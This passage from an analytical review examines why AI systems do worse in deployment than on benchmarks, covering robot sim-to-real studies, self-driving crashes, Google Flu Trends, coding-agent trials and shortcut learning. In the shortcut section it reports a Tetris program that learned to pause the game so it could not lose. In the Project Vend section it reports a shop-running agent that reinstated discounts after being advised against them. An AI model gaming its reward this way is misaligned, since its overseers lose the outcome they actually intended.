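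Success rates capture only part of the performance lost between simulation and the physical world. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes also measuring how far the robot's movements diverge from the simulated ones. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a policy for pushing and turning a cube succeeded 99.2% of the time in simulation and in 19 of 25 real attempts (76%). The real attempts also took longer, averaging 78 control steps compared with 26 in simulation. The real cube turned too far or not far enough, and the robot often recovered by trying again.

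### A collapse, a partial drop and a clean transfer on one arm

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison in *One Phase Is Enough*. They trained robot-arm policies to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block into a target position, and insert a square peg with 2 mm of clearance. They calibrated the simulated cameras and motors against the real arm, and varied friction, lighting and appearance during training.

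The study that introduced DRIFT compared two ways of training a policy that sees only through a camera. In the usual method, a "teacher" policy first learns by reinforcement learning (RL) with access to the exact positions of objects, and a "student" policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions from camera images. In DRIFT, the camera policy learns the task directly by RL, using a vision network that was pretrained on natural images and stays fixed. The study also tested the student with a fixed vision network and with one that could change during training.

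| Task | Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T | Copy a teacher, changeable vision network | 92.1% | 16.7% | 30 |
| Push the T | Copy a teacher, fixed vision network | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Push the T | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Insert the peg | Copy a teacher, changeable vision network | 74.6% | 6.7% | 30 |
| Insert the peg | Copy a teacher, fixed vision network | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
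| Insert the peg | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
| Lift the cube | Copy a teacher, fixed vision network | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |
| Lift the cube | DRIFT | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |

The worst peg policy succeeded twice in 30 attempts. Random movement would almost never insert a peg, so this is close to chance and counts as a catastrophic failure. The drop from 92.1% to 16.7% on the T is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 successes in 30 attempts is about 7% to 34%. If anything, the real-world figures overstate how well the methods work, because Marangola and colleagues gave three trained policies per method a short trial on the real arm and reported full results only for the best.

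On the T task, the best and worst policies were 7 points apart in simulation and 60 points apart on the arm, although both came from the same simulator. The choice of vision network mattered just as much. Three DRIFT policies with different fixed networks inserted the peg 82%, 73% and 73% of the time in simulation, but 67%, 3% and 10% on the arm.

Marangola and colleagues suggest that the student policies do worse partly because the teacher acts on information the student can't see, and partly because copying produces less robust behaviour. They tested robustness by changing the simulator, such as making objects heavier, shifting the camera view or shoving the gripper. The student policies lost about 42% of their usual success rate, compared with 14% for DRIFT. Running these tests first would have given a developer some warning of the collapse.

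### How well simulation ranks policies

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five systems on a robot arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Four were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and used one of the other four for grasping. None had trained on data from the real arm. Each attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table.

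The agent's success rate fell from 84% to 64%, and the other four systems fell from 67% to 53%, 56% to 24%, 49% to 18% and 24% to 16%. Two of the five lost more than half of their successes, but the order stayed the same. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robots knocked it out of place. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size.

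In both studies, simulation predicted which policy was best more reliably than how often it would succeed. The policies were easier to rank in Hickok's trial because their simulated scores were spread widely, from 24% to 84%.

Simulation can also underestimate a policy. *Splat2Act* (2026) tested two policies in a real office and in a simulated reconstruction of it. One policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts in simulation and 63.9% in reality, and the other in 50.0% and 58.3%. Each simulated figure comes from only 12 attempts, so one more success would have raised it by 8 points. The robot was less precise in reality, but its flexible gripper and rubber fingertips allowed some poor grasps to succeed.

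The differences in *SimFoundry* (2026) are much larger. A model called π0 stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. Hickok notes that studies which rebuild real scenes in a simulator mostly test policies trained on real data. For those policies, the simulator is the unfamiliar environment. This suggests that much of the gap comes from moving to an unfamiliar setting, in either direction, and that the physical world is not always harder than the simulator.

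### Drones that race people

Drone racing shows that transfer from simulation can also work at high speed. At 20 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay makes the controller's estimate of a drone's position wrong by a metre, and the gates in one recent race had openings only 1.5 metres wide.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained in simulation made real flights, including races with a human pilot, without further training, although the simulator's model of flight incorporated real-world data. The human pilot knew the track and had two hours of practice before the recorded races.

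*MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that used only its onboard sensors and won both the individual time trial and the knockout races between AI and human pilots at a competition in April 2025. It came third in a race among four AI drones because it had no means of avoiding collisions. Its designers had built it for the other events and expected this weakness. Such drones perform extremely well on a known type of course with fixed gates.

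### Robot models that depend on the position of the camera

Vision-language-action models score very well on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one feature of the tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of them.

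| Model | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 34.3% |

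The models performed fairly well with reworded instructions, apparently because they mostly ignored them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the model usually reached for the original object.

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. A model told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached for where the bottle usually stood, even after the researchers had removed it. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. These models had largely memorised movements for particular scenes, much as the Atari agents had learned to return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle.

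Newer models hold up better when tasks are altered. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares a model that reasons before acting with π0.5, a successor to π0, on LIBERO-PRO. π0.5 scored 0.75% and 20.8% on the two types of change that hurt it most, while the reasoning model scored about 57% on both. On the other two types, π0.5 scored about 96% and the reasoning model scored 73% and 60%, so the reasoning model was more consistent but not better on every type.

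*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested eight models while changing the simulated hardware setup in increasing steps, and found that larger changes caused more failures. The models' pooled success rate was 93% with no change, 91% at the first level, 77% at the third and 51% at the fifth. A team whose robot closely matches the one in the benchmark may therefore see almost no loss, while a team using the same model on a very different setup may see its success rate nearly halve.

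All of these results come from simulators. They make failure on a real robot plausible, because camera positions vary slightly between laboratories, but they don't measure such failures.

### Pretraining on games for use on robots

Two studies have tested whether game experience helps robots on real hardware, and both found some benefit.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, recorded people playing 31 computer games, including Minecraft and Stardew Valley, and trained a model to predict players' mouse and keyboard actions from the screen. They trained one version on 259 hours of these recordings, and another on the same recordings plus more than 1,000 hours of YouTube gameplay, for which a separate model had inferred the players' actions. They then trained both versions, and a copy with no game training, on 208 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a cube in a box.

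The copy without game experience succeeded in 70% of 30 attempts, and both game-trained versions in 80%. The difference of three successes could easily be chance. In simulation, the smaller set of recordings raised the success rate on LIBERO from 84.8% to 96.6%, but adding the YouTube data reduced it to 92.2%. On a simulated navigation test, only the YouTube data helped, raising success from 75.3% to 83.3%.

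Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *From Gameplay to Policy*. They built a virtual-reality cooking game, collected ten hours of play, and trained a model to predict where a player's hand would make contact and where it would go next. They used these predictions to guide a humanoid robot trained on ten demonstrations of each of three tasks. It succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 30 of 60 for a robot trained on the demonstrations alone. A third version with the same design but no game data succeeded 28 times, so the design alone does not explain the gain.

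These results are evidence against the broad claim that skills from games do not carry over, but they don't show that an agent can learn by trial and error in a game and then work in a kitchen. In both studies, the model learned from people playing the games, and the robot still needed real demonstrations. The cooking game was also designed to record hand movements that a robot could use.

Conventional simulation can help in the same way. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm moved chess pieces after training on 32 to 256 real demonstrations. A model that was first trained in simulation did better on the real arm in all five comparisons, by a wide margin when there were few real demonstrations.

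### Which robot failures foresight could have prevented

The physical trials measure the gap, but they are a poor test of whether it arises because the systems cannot learn prospectively. In most of them, as in the altered Atari games, conditions change only once, after training and without warning. A learner could not have anticipated that the real bin would be lighter. At most, it could have noticed the bin sliding and pushed more gently the next time.

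Many of these policies keep no record of earlier attempts. Those in Marangola and colleagues' study choose each action from only the current image and joint state, so a policy that knocks over a bin will do it again the next time it faces the same situation.

Researchers also try to keep physical conditions constant. Hickok fixed the lighting and the camera and compared each scene with a reference picture. Over 225 real trials, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. He ran the four vision-language-action models in alternating blocks so that slow drift would not favour any of them. These controls make the comparison fair, but they remove the kind of change that prospective learning is supposed to handle.

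In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, repeated experiments gradually and unintentionally dented the polystyrene cube and rounded its corners, which the policy used as pivots to turn it. This wear was predictable, and a learner that expected it could have switched to another way of turning the cube. But the paper attributes the main difference from simulation to incorrect physical parameters, which would have affected a new cube as well.

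Marangola and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the gap can have other causes. On the T task, the gap was 75 points for the worst method and 23 for DRIFT. Neither method trained the policy on tasks that required learning for a later, different task, so the reduction of more than two-thirds came from training changes unrelated to foresight.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a longer record than any robot arm, in surroundings that change. They are a less direct test of simulation because developers also use large amounts of real driving.

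Simulation is useful for testing self-driving vehicles mainly because crashes are rare. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that an average human driver crashes about once every 540,000 miles, so an equally safe test fleet would need to drive more than five million miles to produce ten crashes. *TeraSim* ran about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received the exact positions of everything around it, so the estimate excludes perception errors. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

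The best-documented system on public roads is Waymo's driverless taxi service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues that compared its crash rates with human benchmarks. The earlier study covered 7.1 million miles and found that the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The later study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

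*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, autonomous vehicles had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general. The reductions were almost as large in comparison with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance features.

Waymo employees led the crash studies, and the results apply only to the cities and conditions in which the company chooses to operate. The results still contradict any general claim that AI agents fail catastrophically once they leave the test environment. They are less informative about deaths, because Waymo had driven only 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate one would expect only two or three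 deaths.

Self-driving cars with low average crash rates can still fail in strange ways. In December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said in February 2024 that the pickup's odd orientation had led the software to mispredict where it would go.

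A more serious failure happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Both failures began with a scene the software had not learned to handle, and nothing earlier had indicated that such a scene was coming. Better prospective learning would probably not have prevented the first Phoenix collision or the one in San Francisco. Waymo's software wrongly predicted the next few seconds, which is different from failing to learn for a later task.

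The second collision in Phoenix is different because another Waymo taxi had already hit the same truck that day. If the software had learned from the first collision and updated the second taxi in time, that taxi might have kept its distance. This would have required quick learning and communication between cars, but not a forecast of how traffic changes over time.

In the Future Learning Collective's example, a car trained in cities failed to recognise a trailer on a country road. Its developers could have foreseen that it would leave the city and collected data from country roads first, but the car could not have worked this out from pictures of city streets. In practice, engineers do much of the work of preparing a self-driving car for the future. Waymo's engineers updated the software across the fleet within about a month of the two collisions in Phoenix.

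## Field studies of AI systems at work

The Future Learning Collective first cites the failure of Google Flu Trends, a well-documented case of a deployed forecasting system going wrong as the world changed. Language-model agents have a much shorter record at work, and studies of them mostly measure how much useful work a system with a high benchmark score does, rather than whether it gets worse as the world changes.

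### Google Flu Trends

Clinics in the United States report what percentage of their visits are for flu-like illness, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the figures one to two weeks later. Google Flu Trends, which started in November 2008, estimated the same percentage from web searches about a day after each week ended. Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with CDC figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. If Q is the share of searches that are on this list and P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, the model had the form

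log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log(Q / (1 − Q)),

where past data fixed a and b. The model therefore relied on people continuing to search in the same way when they had flu.

Google Flu Trends was first tested on a flu season that its developers had left out of the fitting. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), who worked at Google and the CDC, report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the estimates matched that season about as well as the others. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) then compared ten seasons of estimates with official figures. The table gives R², the share of the week-to-week variation in the official figures that the estimates account for.

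| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, afterwards | Updated model, fitting period | Updated model, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

R² can hide large errors because it ignores scale. Estimates that are always double the true figure still get a perfect score. In the 2012–13 season, the Google Flu Trends model had a national R² of 0.90, yet it put the number of flu visits above the normal baseline at 2.68 times the official figure. It estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of visits, when the true peak was 6.1%. It also placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

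The earlier failure was an underestimate. When a pandemic flu virus spread in spring 2009, the original model picked up only about 3% of the extra visits nationally. Its estimates stayed near the normal baseline, so a system meant to detect outbreaks largely missed this one.

Cook and colleagues could see what people had searched for, so the evidence on the 2009 failure is fairly direct. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or about their symptoms, made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the number of doctor visits for flu would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures. The outbreak also began in spring, and people may search differently when they fall ill outside winter. The official figures may have shifted because people with mild symptoms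 seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 search terms, most of them more directly about flu. The new model followed the autumn wave closely at the national level. But from August 2011, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

Google's changes to its search engine are a likely cause of these later errors. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with the model's errors. Heavy news coverage probably added to the overestimate in 2012–13, but it can't explain two years of high estimates. Olson and colleagues point out that Google never disclosed the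 full list of search terms the model used, which makes the causes hard to identify. Nobody has been able to determine how much of the error came from changes in people's behaviour and how much came from changes in the search engine.

Much of the later error could have been avoided without foreseeing either. One week's error predicted the next week's, and the errors varied with the time of year. The model's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC figures that allowed for the season. Combining the two and correcting for the model's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232. These methods mostly track change after it happens, though the seasonal adjustment does anticipate a regular pattern.

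The pandemic was a harder problem because the original model's data contained only seasonal flu and held little information about how people would search during a pandemic that began in spring. Google Flu Trends is therefore good evidence that a fixed model can fail as the world changes, but weaker evidence that prospective learning would have prevented the failure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, as the article *Social media* notes.

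### Agents that write software

Programming is the best-studied use of language-model agents at work. By early 2025 the best models could fix more than 60% of the bugs in a popular version of SWE-bench, so people might have expected them to save programmers a lot of time.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

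The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This result would seriously disappoint a company that had paid for the tools, but the developers still got the work done. The trial measured people working with AI rather than AI alone, and these people knew their projects unusually well.

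*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes METR's follow-up, which used newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The experiment therefore probably underestimated the benefit. Within about a year, the slowdown had disappeared and may have become a substantial gain.

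Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked the people who maintain open-source projects to judge code that agents had written for benchmark tasks. About half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough to accept, even after METR allowed for the fact that maintainers also reject some human work. This is a discount of roughly one half on the benchmark score. Some of it should be recoverable in practice, because a human programmer would get comments and a chance to revise, and the agents did not. (Faulty benchmark tasks can distort such scores as well.)

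Large datasets from ordinary work show a big rise in coding activity. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (2026) reported 2.09 times the baseline number of merge requests (proposals to change a shared body of code). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

At the top of that range, coding activity is 2.8 times its former level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so there is more than twice as much coding activity per release. This can happen without any failure by the AI. If people still review, test and plan each release at the old speed, faster coding mostly adds to the work waiting for them. Some of the extra code may also be of little use, and activity counts don't separate it from useful code that is waiting for release.

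These findings point to a large gap between what agents produce and what people can use, but they do not support a general claim of catastrophic failure. METR's follow-up suggests that part of the gap is shrinking.

### Whole projects, open research and a small shop

Agents do much worse when they have to deliver a whole project without help. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

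This result is far below the high scores that models were getting on professional exams and coding tests. It shows that those scores poorly predicted performance on complete jobs, many of which need specialised software and several kinds of file. It is weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are based on much stronger models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers. Strong coding scores would have predicted the engineering success but not the rejection. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that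 an agent can be good at engineering and still lack research judgement.

*Project Vend* (2025) allows a closer comparison with a simulator. Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending business Vending-Bench, and the AI developer Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, whereas the closely related Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned $500 into about $2,200 on average in Vending-Bench.

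The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Someone pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if nearly all the customers were employees. The agent then announced that it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days.

The shop failed as a business, though its losses were small and nobody was harmed. The agent went back to offering discounts despite useful advice, which is the clearest sign in these studies of a missing ability to learn for future use. Its other mistakes have simpler explanations. For example, real customers bargained and joked with it more than the simulated ones had.

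In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop was run by newer models with better record-keeping tools and procedures that forced them to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. The improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes, but written procedures can carry a lesson forward without the model having to learn it.

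### When deployment loss exceeds benchmark loss

A system can do worse at work than on a benchmark even if it handles each type of task equally well in both places, because an organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. The economist Gans (2026) models this in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper about AI's uneven performance across tasks. In his model, a system does worse in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are those it handles worst.

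If a system made mistakes in 2% of routine customer replies and 30% of disputed invoices, its error rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of each would be 16%.

| | Routine replies | Disputed invoices | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Firm A | 20% | 80% | 24.4% |
| Firm B | 90% | 10% | 4.8% |

With two tasks, the gap is

deployment loss − benchmark loss = (u − b)(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

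where u and b are the shares of disputed invoices in the firm's work and in the benchmark, and ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ are the error rates on invoices and replies. For Firm A this is 0.3 × 28, or 8.4 percentage points. For Firm B it is −11.2 points, so the system does much better in use than on the benchmark.

The mix of tasks also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the error rate on invoices would lower the overall error rate by 12 points at Firm A, 1.5 at Firm B and 7.5 on the benchmark. Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task so that each organisation can weight the results by its own mix.

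Applying the weights requires knowing which tasks are hard for the system, and this is not always obvious. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. The paper's model places tasks along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so it is least reliable in the middle of a long gap between points.

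Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If the points are scattered at random, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap overall. The expected squared error is also twice what a test would measure if it counted every gap equally. Doubling the number of points halves both errors but leaves their ratio unchanged, so a better model can still surprise its users. A benchmark that drew its tasks the same way users do would not have this bias, because its tasks would fall in the long gaps just as often.

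Neither model needs change over time to produce a gap, so a learner's ability to anticipate the future would not narrow it. The models show how such gaps can arise, but not how much of any observed gap arises this way.

### The origin of the "37% gap"

Companies that sell AI services often repeat the claim that agents perform 37% worse in production than in the laboratory. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* presents this as the central finding of a study of six agents on 300 business tasks, and bases advice for hospitals and banks on it. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* attributes the same figure to a 2026 analysis by another company, Kili Technology.

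The study Firstsource refers to, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), did not measure the gap. Mehta attributes the figure to research at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and cites, by reference number, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which was actually written by Shu, Das and colleagues.

That report contains no production data. Shu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of agents on 30 handmade scenarios in each of three fields. One language model played the customer, another simulated the results of the agents' actions, and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded. In software development, the team succeeded in 90% of the scenarios and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points, or 11 scenarios. The difference was 30 points in travel planning and 10 in mortgages.

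The number almost certainly comes from this source, because Mehta quotes the team's 90% and the single agent's 53–60% in the same sentence as the supposed gap. The original figure describes the largest benefit of using several agents in a simulation. None of the sources in this chain of citations measured the same agent in a laboratory and then in production.

Mehta also proposes a combined score for cost, speed, accuracy, safety and reliability. He reports in the abstract that it predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Readers could easily misunderstand this figure, because he measured "production success" by asking 15 experts whether each agent was ready to deploy. None of them observed the agents in deployment as part of the study.

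Mehta's reliability test is more informative, though it also took place in the laboratory. An agent based on GPT-4 succeeded on 72.3% of single attempts and succeeded eight times in a row on 58.3% of tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 72.3% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 7%. The agent's failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain tasks, as in Gans's models. The data should be read with some caution, because another agent scored higher on eight successes in a row (72.8%) than on single attempts (70.3%). That would be impossible on the same set of tasks, but Mehta ran the reliability test on a smaller sample.

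### How supervision changes the result

Organisations rarely let an agent work entirely alone, so the joint performance of the agent and its supervisors is often what matters to them. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by trying different rules for when a person should check the agent's work, finding the cheapest rule that meets a required level of reliability, and confirming the result on new cases.

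The study applied the method to 16 agent systems and 750 cases from clinical audits. Two of the systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but they needed different amounts of human checking. Suppose two systems are each wrong in 28% of cases and people can check 35% of the cases. If one system's mistakes are all among the cases it marks as doubtful, the checkers can catch every one. If the other's mistakes are spread evenly and the checkers pick cases at random, about 18% of all cases will still contain a mistake.

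Companies seem to rely heavily on supervision. *Measuring agents in production* (Pan, 2025) combined interviews with a survey covering 86 deployed systems. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The study covers only deployed systems, so it can't show how many failed before deployment. It suggests that field data contain few collapses partly because companies give agents short tasks and catch many of the errors. An agent that returns its work to a person within ten steps also has little need to learn for the future.

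### Separating change over time from other causes

To find out how much of a failure is due to change over time, researchers need at least three scores for the same unchanged system: one on the benchmark, one on real work when it starts, and one on real work later. The total loss is then

benchmark − later = (benchmark − start) + (start − later).

The first difference includes the effects of a different mix of tasks, difficult customers and anything else already present on the first day. The second includes the effects of changes in the work after that, although researchers would have to check that the later cases weren't simply harder.

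Google Flu Trends comes closest to this design. The original model had a national R² of 0.91 while Google was fitting it and at least 0.75 in live use before the pandemic. It then missed nearly all of the first pandemic wave. The initial drop in live use was therefore modest, and the severe failure came when the outbreak and people's searches changed. The comparison still doesn't show how much of the loss foresight could have prevented.

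None of the studies of language-model agents makes the same separation. METR ran two trials at different times, but the tools and many of the developers changed between them. The maintainers judged finished code, the freelance projects were all complete before the agents saw them, and both research questions stayed the same throughout. *Project Vend* lasted long enough for an agent to repeat a mistake, but its second phase changed the model, tools and procedures at the same time.

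Vendors often attribute failures to change over time. Firstsource describes an agent that processes requests for medical treatment until an insurer changes its rules and makes the agent's logic obsolete. Prefactor describes performance declining over the first 90 days. Both accounts are plausible, but neither company gives data on how common such failures are.

A company could run the missing experiment with data it already collects. It would compare a frozen copy of an agent with one that keeps a record of past cases, as in the test proposed for forecasting systems. It would also add a third copy, retrained every month, and give all three the same new cases. If the retrained copy's lead over the frozen one grew, something would have changed that retraining could correct for. To isolate foresight, the company would look at the first cases after each change, before any copy had seen its effects.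 If the copy with a record did better on those cases, and only when earlier cases had contained a clue to the change, it would have learned something prospectively.

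## Other explanations for the same failures

An agent may fail in the real world because it learned the wrong thing in training or because its benchmark measured the wrong thing, and either can happen even if the world doesn't change. Researchers have direct evidence for several explanations of this kind, so anyone who blames missing tests of future-oriented learning has to show that these explanations don't account for the same failures.

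### Cues that hold only in the benchmark

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned very little about pneumonia, because it could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

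A toy experiment in the same paper shows why an ordinary test misses the problem. A small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the right answer in training, so using shape gave the network no advantage over using the other two.

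With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it usually contains the same cue. In RL, an agent can also find a shortcut to the reward. One program meant to learn Tetris instead learned to pause the game so that it couldn't lose. The Pong agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had also learned a shortcut, which was to follow the opponent's paddle.

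Geirhos and colleagues interpret the sim-to-real gap in the same way, as the result of a policy adapting to details of the simulation.

In one experiment from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), text classifiers chose between two labels, and a cue involving actors was correlated with the correct label in the training texts. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training and after invariance training, which penalises a classifier for relying on cues whose link to the label varies between groups of training data.

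| Test texts | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Clean texts | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Ordinary training did better in two of the three conditions and had a higher unweighted average, at 73.4% against 70.4%. A developer who saw only the average would choose ordinary training, even though its classifier falls close to chance when the cue reverses.

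### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that copies of a system trained in the same way often fail differently. If a shortcut were simply the best rule for the training data, the copies should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. These models may behave very differently outside the test, and chance can decide which one developers get.

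D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures. Most of the fall was common to all the copies, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not the 56-point drop in the average.

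Their forecasting example shows how two models can fit the same data and still disagree about the future. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (βS/N − 1/D) I,

where S of the N people can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S/N is close to 1, so case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose one forecaster assumes that β is 0.3 and D is 10, while another assumes that β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the forecaster who assumes ten infectious days predicts a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the one who assumes two days predicts 4.5%.

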